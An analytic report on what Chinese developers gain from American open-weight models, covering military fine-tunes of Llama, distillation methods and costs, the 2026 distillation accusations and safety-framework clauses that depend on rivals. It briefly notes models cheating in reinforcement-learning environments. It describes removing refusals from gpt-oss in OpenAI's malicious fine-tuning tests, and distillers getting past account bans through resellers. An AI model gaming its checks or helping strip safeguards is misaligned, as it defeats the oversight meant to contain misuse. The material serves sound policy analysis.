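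ChatBIT's test results are a better reason for doubt. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis, reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE. These metrics score an answer by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues will tend to share their wording, whether or not its answers are more useful.

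Published accounts disagree about which version of Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2, as does RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from Singapore. But Pomfret and Pang date the model to February 2023, when Meta announced the first Llama, and Cheung's figure of one trillion training tokens also fits that version. If the researchers used the first Llama, they built ChatBIT on a leaked model.

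Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which it had few ways to enforce. GZERO Media reported a fuller reply in which Meta called the role of a single outdated American model irrelevant.

Cheung found other military projects. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a large defence company, used Llama 2 in a simulation of radar jamming. Llama chose the general settings, while software that learned by trial and error made the quick adjustments. Adding Llama raised the jamming strategy's score by roughly 25 to 31%. Researchers at NORINCO, an arms maker under American sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces. Other researchers studied Llama for police work in the city of Yueqing.

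The papers show that a rival can use American weights. Chinese military researchers could get Llama's weights, adapt them cheaply and run experiments. But none of these researchers used Llama to train a stronger general model, and the papers do not establish Cheung's broader conclusion that Llama is improving China's defence capabilities.

### How much time Llama saved

The time saved depends on what each developer could have used instead. A developer who takes the weights also gets the design and the compatible software. The estimates in the last column are rough and rely mainly on release dates.

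| Project | Used from Llama | Alternative at the time | Probable saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B, November 2023 | Design and software | Designs in published papers | Weeks to a few months |
| DeepSeek's first general model, late 2023 | Design and software | Designs in published papers | Weeks to a few months |
| ChatBIT, June 2024 | Weights | Yi-34B, from November 2023 | Up to eight months at first, none by June 2024 |
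| NORINCO and AVIC studies, August and October 2024 | Weights | Qwen2-72B | Little or none |
| Small R1 models, January 2025 | Weights | Qwen2.5 | Little or none |

The alternatives matter most for the R1 models. DeepSeek pre-trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, in a little under two months. A conventional 70-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for each token, so training one on the same amount of text would have taken about 1.9 times as much computing, or more than three months on the same chips. By starting from Llama, DeepSeek avoided that work, but it could also have started from Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had published in September 2024. Qwen's licence may have been an obstacle, since Meinhardt and colleagues say it limited the 72-billion-parameter version to research.

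These estimates assume that the Chinese alternatives would have existed without Llama, but they might have come later or been weaker. *Yi* lists Qwen among the models that followed a similar design to Llama's, and Alibaba's engineers could study each Llama release while building their own models. If Qwen2.5 would have arrived six months later without Llama, American weights saved Chinese developers far more time than the table shows. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he did not see how the United States could keep China away from this knowledge, because the two countries' best AI scientists work together so much. On that view, Qwen would have arrived at most a little later without Llama.

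The most important cases may also be unknown. Outsiders could inspect Yi's architecture because 01.AI published the model, and they know about ChatBIT because its developers wrote a paper. A company that fine-tuned Llama for a closed product, or an army laboratory with a better system than ChatBIT, might not have disclosed it.

Training on Llama's outputs would be even harder to detect, since the new model could have a different design and contain none of Llama's weights. Llama 3.1 405B was the obvious candidate in the summer of 2024, when it was probably better than any published Chinese model and its licence allowed developers to train other models on its outputs. If a leading Chinese laboratory did so, it may have gained more than all the projects in the table combined.

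### From Llama to Qwen

By 2025 Chinese models had replaced Llama as the usual starting point for many developers. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, and American developers' models for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Early in 2025, users began deriving more new models from Chinese models than from American ones. By September, 63% of new derived models on the site were based on a Chinese model.

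Foreign developers who switched from American to Chinese models did so partly because the Chinese models were better, and probably also because their licences were less restrictive. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, while Meta's Llama licence set more conditions.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times, while a company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. Alibaba also publishes Qwen in many sizes, which gives users more files to download and more models to modify. Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has complete data, because people can run open models on any suitable computer.

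*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) measured use more directly, by searching about 21 million scientific papers for the names of language models. Text classifiers then separated papers that used a model in their research from papers that only mentioned one, with about 89% accuracy. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin separately analysed papers that used only one family of models, because their authors had to choose it, whereas a paper that compares many models may include Llama just for completeness.

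| Model family | Share of 2026 papers using one family | Share of 2026 papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Llama's share of the single-family papers peaked at 12.0% in 2025. Open-weight models overall reached 44.0% of these papers in 2026, and Chinese models made up about three fifths of that share.

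Much of the change came from scientists in China. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, and 15.0% used a non-Chinese one. Among papers with no visible link to China, 18.5% still used a non-Chinese open-weight model, about twice the 9.2% that used a Chinese one.

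The 15.0% is also evidence that researchers in China still use American weights. It includes French and other non-Chinese models, so the American share is lower, but Llama is by far the most common non-Chinese model across all papers.

### The American releases of 2025 and 2026

The low figures for gpt-oss come from the first half of 2026, at least five months after OpenAI published it. Dunivin does not report how many of those papers had Chinese authors. In December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the larger gpt-oss model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. One of them, R1, had come out more than six months before gpt-oss. Judging by that ranking, a Chinese developer had little reason to start from OpenAI's model, but only three of the 22 beat it on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. OpenAI's model was also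 much smaller than R1, so it could have been useful to a developer with few chips.

With Muse Spark Open, Meta supplied more of the supporting software itself. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), whose title confirms which closed model the weights came from, announced code for running the model efficiently and tools for training it further. Developers around the world already build AI models with PyTorch, an open-source library, so a foreign laboratory could start using the new tools quickly. This shortens the adoption time a in the formula min(D, r + a).

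Dunivin's papers cannot show whether Chinese developers have used Muse Spark Open, because the data end almost four months before the release. A laboratory that downloaded the weights in October may also need several months to build something with them and publish it.

### American companies on Chinese models

Some American companies now build on Chinese weights. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent because it was good, fast and cheap.

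Price seems to be an important reason developers use open-weight models. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, told Axios in July 2026 that use of open-weight models had surged over the past quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". He was talking about open models in general, but the strongest of them were Chinese.

Chinese weights do little to extend the American lead. Airbnb, which uses them, is not trying to build a frontier model, and the American laboratories that are trying already have better models of their own. The American developers who gain most are those further behind the frontier, who can fine-tune Qwen or Kimi without paying for pre-training, much as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned Llama to make two of its small R1 models.

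## Technical tests of what a developer gains from having the weights

Known cases of reuse depend on what developers chose to disclose, so experiments are a better guide to how much weights help a developer. They suggest that a laboratory with a strong model's weights can copy many of its skills into another model very cheaply. Building a model stronger than any existing one takes much more work, and having the weights saves only a modest part of that work.

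### What a laboratory can do with the files

A laboratory that downloads a model can run it without supervision and fine-tune it on data it would never send to a foreign company, such as military records. It can also remove the safeguards and compress the model by storing each parameter less precisely. Red Hat AI's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-FP8-block*, a compressed copy of Meta's small open model, uses 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 and needs about half the memory.

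Two more uses matter most for building other models. The laboratory can generate as much training text as its chips allow, including the model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers of closed models often hide that reasoning, and Google probably began hiding Gemini's because it feared distillation, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models. The laboratory can also read the probability the model gives to every possible next token.

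### Distillation with and without the weights

A language model writes by giving each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picking one. In the strict form of distillation, a "student" model learns to give the same probabilities as a "teacher". *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) sets out the objective, which in simpler notation is to make this quantity as small as possible:

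L(θ) = E[ Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | sₜ) · log( p(v | sₜ) / q(v | sₜ) ) ]

Here θ is the student's weights, and sₜ is the prompt plus the teacher's output before position t. The teacher assigns token v the probability p(v | sₜ), and the student assigns it q(v | sₜ), which depends on θ. The sums run over every position in the answer and every token in the vocabulary, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. L is zero when the student's probabilities always match the teacher's.

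Suppose only two tokens could come next, and the teacher assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the student assigns 50% to each. This position adds 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, to the total. Training changes the student's weights to lower the total.

A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text, so the student has to learn from the tokens that the teacher happened to pick. Writing yₜ for the token at position t, the objective becomes:

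L_text(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log q(yₜ | sₜ) ]

On average the two objectives differ by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so the same student is best for both. But text carries less information than the teacher's probabilities. In the example, the student would need dozens of samples to learn that the probability was 90% and not 80%. The closed model's developer can also block the customer's account before the customer collects enough samples.

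A teacher whose weights are available can also score text that the student wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then lowers the average difference between the student's log-probability and the teacher's (student minus teacher) over those tokens. The student learns to recover from mistakes that the teacher would never make. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who rarely gets into a novice's positions. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade each of the novice's moves.

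Lambert writes that strict distillation is impossible through a company's interface because the interface doesn't reveal the necessary information. A customer could ask the closed model to grade a whole answer, but that gives one score for what may be thousands of tokens.

Even developers who have the weights seldom use all the probabilities. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 10,000-token answer would produce 1.5 billion probabilities. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), the most widely adopted method scores only the token that the student picked. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise that compares the models on the student's few most likely tokens. So in practice the main advantage of having the weights is probably that the teacher can score the student's own answers.

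Some methods need more than one set of weights. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses two versions of the teacher, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks.) A company that publishes both versions therefore gives away more than one that publishes only the finished model.

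### How much compute distillation saves

Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on a small model, according to Thinking Machines. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of chip time and brought the model to 67.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation took 1,800 hours and reached 74.4%.

Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment. It first trained a student with 8 billion parameters on 400,000 answers from another model, and the student scored 60% on the same competition. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% using about 77,000 further prompts. Thinking Machines estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed a total of about 2 million answers to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used one-ninth of the compute if the answers already existed, and one-thirtieth if the laboratory had to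 generate them. The 2 million figure is an extrapolation, and the competition has only 30 problems.

Distillation saves less compute on broader tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines four Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, distillation improved scores as much as using more than a hundred times the pre-training compute would have, but on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, it was equivalent to only several times the compute. The distilled models still scored lower than R1, and the smallest ones scored much lower.

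| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed to match a wide range of a model's skills by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. Many Chinese companies have about a tenth of the leading American companies' compute, so distillation would narrow their disadvantage without removing it. As Epoch AI says, the evidence is patchy, and most of it comes from student models trained only on a teacher's text. Students whose developers have the teacher's weights might do somewhat better.

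Developers also distil their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each learned from several specialist models, which their developers had trained separately for areas such as mathematics or code. A laboratory with a rival's weights could add the rival's model as another teacher. This would take some extra work if the rival's model and the laboratory's own split text into different tokens.

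### Training further from open weights

A laboratory can also start from the downloaded model and train it further, which helps a great deal in small experiments. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compares two models of about 1.1 billion parameters. One began as TinyLlama, an open model trained mostly on English, and scored 27.1 on a Portuguese benchmark after further training. The other had the same design but started from random weights and scored 11.7.

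More pre-training makes a model a better starting point for further training. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) tested this with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model whose developers also published copies saved at different points in its training. The task was a narrow reasoning problem that gets harder as it requires looking more steps ahead. A copy from step 1,000 learned to look 8 steps ahead with about an eighth of the compute that a model with random weights needed. A copy from step 100,000 learned to look 24 steps ahead with about a ninth of the compute that the copy from step 1,000 needed.

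A developer can make a downloaded model bigger before training it further. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) enlarged models by copying some of their layers and internal components. The enlarged models, with up to 70 billion parameters, were 10.6% more accurate than models trained from scratch with the same additional compute.

All these experiments compare starting from an open model with starting from nothing. A leading Chinese laboratory already has a strong model of its own, so its gain depends on how much better the American model is.

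In the most informative large example, the American company Cursor, which makes software for programmers, built its Composer 2 coding model on the weights of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training, mostly on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from the same Kimi weights and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that the newer model kept up with those two leading closed models on coding tests, including Cursor's own.

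So a company can take an open model to the frontier in one field. But Cursor says that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into its own training, and the rest into Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. Starting from Moonshot's weights therefore saved about 15% of the total. Cursor is now working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much compute.

### Ten billion tokens from Muse Spark Open

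A laboratory that has a model's weights can generate training data with relatively little compute. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, uses 42 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Generating one token therefore takes about 84 billion operations, and generating ten billion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²⁰. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ operations that a large training run might take.

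Ten billion tokens is a useful amount. Epoch AI says about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, while Lambert's team used 20 billion to fine-tune its open model Olmo 3. Training a student on the data takes more computation than generating it, because training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Training a student as large as Muse Spark Open would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, a forty-thousandth of the large run.

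These costs are also small in dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the top speed of an H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. They assume that renting one costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 5% of that speed, generating ten billion tokens would take about 4,700 chip-hours and cost $7,000 to $14,000. Sixty-four chips could finish in about three days. Anthropic's Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune (2026), so the same number of tokens would cost $500,000. Fable's answers would be better, but Anthropic could end the developer's access to it.

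Memory is more of an obstacle than speed. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, Muse Spark Open's 816 billion parameters take up 816 gigabytes, which would fit on the two Mac Studios that Meta used. At 4 bits they would theoretically take up 408 gigabytes, but real 4-bit files are bigger because developers usually leave some parts uncompressed and store extra numbers for decoding the rest. *Muse Glimmer 30B NVFP4*, a 4-bit copy of Meta's small model, has 29.8 billion parameters and takes up 23.4 gigabytes instead of 14.9. At the same ratio, Muse Spark Open would need about 640 gigabytes, which is all the memory of eight H800s. The ratio would probably be lower for a larger model, but running the model also takes some working memory.

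### What the weights leave out

The finished weights do not contain the training data in usable form, which can make further training harder, though a skilled team can partly overcome this. When Thinking Machines trained a Qwen model on company documents, it had to keep the model from getting worse at following instructions. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the original training data, but Thinking Machines didn't have Qwen's. It had the model generate substitute data instead, and suspects this may work even better than the original data.

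Weights also do not include the recipe, meaning the choices of data, settings and training stages that produced the model. Developers find a good recipe mainly through experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%. Someone who copies the weights gets the result of the final run and can see the model's design, but does not get the records of failed experiments.

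A rival does not have to repeat every experiment, though, because knowing that something is possible saves a lot of searching. Epoch AI notes that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, even though OpenAI had published little about how it worked. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months.

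Reinforcement-learning environments may be harder to replace. An environment consists of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and a way to check the results. For Composer 2, Cursor built environments that imitate real sessions in its product. beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the hard parts of this training are making the environments varied, stopping models from cheating in them, and grading accurately. A laboratory has to build these abilities itself. The model must also learn from its own attempts, and another model's text can't replace them. Lambert points out that generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a laboratory short of chips will still be short of them after downloading the weights.

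Finally, downloading a model's weights does not give a developer the people who made it. Epoch AI thinks the American companies probably have the best researchers, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. But beren and Lambert both rate the leading Chinese laboratories' engineering highly, so a lack of skilled staff is probably a bigger obstacle for a newcomer than for DeepSeek or Moonshot.

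### The 2026 distillation accusations

Developers can also gain capability from closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers.

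| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored subjects |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, computer use, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and the use of tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, mainly from internet addresses and data attached to the requests. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would make up for some of the reasoning that Anthropic hides. MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Resellers replaced each banned account with a new one, so blocking accounts did not stop them, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek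 employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reported.

None of the three companies had answered in detail when AI Newspaper Today's *Anthropic Accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax of Industrial-Scale Model Distillation* appeared. Later, in July, a White House official said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce replied that there was no evidence for such claims, that they amounted to a double standard, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). The ministry had a point about American companies. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, although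 Moonshot had published those weights for others to use.

Even if Anthropic's account is right, the numbers don't show how much the Chinese companies gained. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. The other two companies' exchanges might total 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But text from a strong teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse, and Lambert doubts that distillation was a crucial factor. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, he argued that Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on Kimi K3 because the two models came out so close together. Only 37 days separated the public release of Fable 5 from the announcement of K3. The ministry also cited the short intervals between American and Chinese models.

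Anthropic argues that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. The company has a commercial interest in this dispute, and it also cites distillation in arguing for tighter controls on chips. Beren disagrees about how much distillation matters, and notes that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without starting from examples of reasoning. If American companies stopped selling to distillers, Chinese laboratories could pay human experts for examples instead, which would be slower and more expensive.

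A laboratory that already has billions of tokens from Claude gains less from the weights of a similar model. It would still gain access to the model's full reasoning, the ability to grade its student model's answers token by token, and a supply of outputs that nobody can cut off.

### How much sooner the next frontier model would arrive

Cursor's figures give a rough idea of how much time a starting model would save a laboratory that has none. If the laboratory's chips always worked at the same speed, having 15% of the compute already done would shorten a seven-month training programme by about a month. The laboratory would save more time if it could also skip some experiments. But the same starting model would provide a smaller share of the compute in a larger project, and only 1.5% in one with ten times the total compute of Composer 2.5.

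A leading Chinese laboratory saves less than this if its own model is already as good, as Moonshot's was by December 2026. It could still use an American open model as a teacher in areas where that model was better. natolambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A laboratory could use a stronger model's answers there for a first round of fine-tuning, but it would then have to do a lot of data filtering and reinforcement learning. A smaller model is also often a better teacher than the most powerful one. A reasonable guess is that the American open releases of late 2026 brought the next Chinese frontier model forward by a few weeks at most.

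Weights from the most capable models would help more. A Chinese laboratory could start from a better base model than its own, read the model's full reasoning, and use it to grade a student model in every subject. That might save a few months, though the laboratory would still need its own environments and enough chips for reinforcement learning.

This estimate covers only the use of the published model as a teacher or a starting point, not any research the model could do itself. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the speed-up that frontier companies got from using their own models as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. By the autumn, Amodei thought it had already changed. None of the experiments on distillation or further training measures how much time a rival would save by using the model for research.

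## Whether companies hold back when rivals release

An open-weight release can make other companies less cautious even if it barely speeds up a foreign rival, because they may decide that their own precautions no longer achieve much. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all written safety frameworks that allow for this reasoning. But there is no clear public case of a company loosening the safeguards on a closed model because someone else published weights. In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its largest training run three weeks after a strong Chinese open release. Open releases have more clearly affected decisions to publish further open models.

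### Clauses that refer to rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the frameworks that Google DeepMind and Meta published in February 2025 describe dangerous capabilities and the precautions each company will take if a model reaches them. All four frameworks take other developers' conduct into account.

| Framework | What other developers do | What the company may then do | Main limit |
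|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards in that area | It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Decline to apply its own | No specific conditions |
| Meta, February 2025 | Already make the same catastrophe possible | Treat its model as below the threshold for stopping work | It must still reduce the risk from a model that gives attackers significant help |
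| Anthropic, July 2026 | Impose a high level of risk across the industry | Go ahead partly because its own contribution is small | It must explain its reasoning, and its board and an oversight trust must approve if the argument plays a major role |

OpenAI's clause covers "High" models, which could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" models, which could open new ones. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI can easily meet this condition after an open-weight release, because users can strip the safeguards from published weights and almost any safeguard on a closed model is stronger than that. The real limit is therefore OpenAI's own judgement of whether the change would "meaningfully increase" the overall risk.

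The threshold in Meta's framework already includes a comparison with other models, so the framework has no separate clause about relaxing its requirements. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If another available model can already enable the same attack, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it. An earlier release by another developer can therefore keep a later Meta model below the threshold without any change of policy.

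Anthropic has also promised to delay in some situations, depending on its rivals. The promises concern "highly capable" models. By the July definition, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is roughly doubling the pace of its own progress. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the promises in full. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models and can all make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

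Another American company could end both promises by publishing the weights of a highly capable model. Anthropic would then no longer be the only company with such a model, and the publisher would struggle to show that it had contained the risk from weights that anyone could modify. Of all the companies' written policies, Anthropic's most strongly supports the claim that one firm's release undermines the others' restraint. A reckless closed release could have the same effect, though, and in April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in cases the promises do not cover.

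### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment applied regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026, and now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

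Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests had turned out to be too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company could not easily meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

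Competition was also part of Anthropic's reasoning for giving up the promise. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation, before the promise had required it to pause.

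Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Critics also object that if the promise had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so from the start. This is a strong objection, because a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have been less honest.

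Anthropic did not list open-weight releases among its reasons. Cheap open models may have added to the commercial pressure, but the company said it was worried about competitors in general, and its main competitors sold closed models. The decision is therefore evidence that competition weakens companies' promises, but it only indirectly shows the effect of open weights.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

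OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss in 2025 is the best-documented case of earlier releases influencing a later one. On 11 July 2025 Altman postponed the release for the second time that summer, saying that the company needed more time for safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. Moonshot published Kimi K2, a strong open model, the same day. OpenAI waited until 5 August, so a rival's release did not make it abandon the tests.

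Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who worked on the tests at OpenAI, described them in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Anyone could fine-tune gpt-oss, so testing it as released would have revealed little about misuse. The researchers therefore did what they thought a capable attacker would do, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a program must break into a system to find hidden text.

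They then compared the altered model with o3 and with other companies' open models. It did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both fields. It was slightly better at some biological tasks than the open models, which included ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but did not substantially advance what was already available. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to publish.

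Comparing gpt-oss with o3 is an absolute test, since the result does not depend on what anyone else has published, whereas comparing it with open models is a marginal test. Because gpt-oss passed both, the study can't show whether OpenAI would have published a High model on the grounds that a Chinese model was just as dangerous. It does show that Chinese open models had become part of the standard OpenAI used to judge its own release.

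The term "worst-case" is also too strong. In its own framework, OpenAI treats any single attempt to bring out a model's full capability as a lower bound, since later methods may bring out more. This matters more for open weights than for a closed model, because the company can't withdraw open weights when someone finds a better method.

### How each release can justify the next

Suppose every developer considers only marginal risk and will publish a model if it raises the current level of risk by no more than δ. If the level starts at b₀ and each release adds the full δ, it reaches b₀ + nδ after n releases. With b₀ at 20 on some scale and δ at 5, six releases raise the risk to 50. A developer with a fixed limit of 40 on total risk would have refused to make the fifth release, which raised the level to 45.

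Developers can also misjudge risk. The unilateralist's curse implies that the developer who most underestimates a danger is likely to publish first, and its model then becomes the baseline for everyone else. No shared standard prevents this. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous, and that Meta gave no public assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework.

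The defence of marginal reasoning is that it reflects the choice a developer faces. If an equally dangerous model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and small companies of a useful tool. A fixed limit could also achieve little. If American companies all stopped at a risk level of 40 and Chinese companies went on to 50, the risk would still reach 50, and the best open models would all be Chinese.

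This defence works for a single release, but it leaves out the risk from later releases that the first makes easier to justify. Suppose each release has a probability p of leading to one more that would not otherwise have happened, and each adds risk δ. The expected total is δ + pδ + p²δ + … = δ/(1 − p). If p is 0.5, the expected risk is twice what the developer counted, and if p is 0.8, it is five times as much. Nobody has measured p. The gpt-oss study documents one comparison with earlier releases, but a ratchet would require a series of them in which the accepted level of danger kept rising.

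Developers can limit the ratchet by keeping the baseline fixed. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic does this for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It asks whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would have to recruit if, for example, only the best AI models of 2023 existed. A dangerous open model released in 2026 would not change the answer. Anthropic also requires its risk reports to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's share of the total is small, but it can still go ahead after acknowledging this.

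### How long Anthropic's restriction on Mythos lasted

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but six weeks later, on 7 April 2026, it offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. If open releases make such restraint useless, an open model of similar ability should have appeared soon afterwards.

| Event in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
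|---|---|
| OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, a closed model that is also much better at cyberattacks than its predecessors | 16 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, to the public | 63 |
| Moonshot publishes Kimi K3, which is still well below Mythos Preview | 111 |
| Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on a general index | 211 |

Open models took about seven months to catch up on general capability, but the timing is less certain in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model on its cyber index was six to seven months behind the frontier. That put it roughly at the frontier's level when Mythos Preview appeared, but the estimate is not precise enough to show whether it had matched Mythos Preview.

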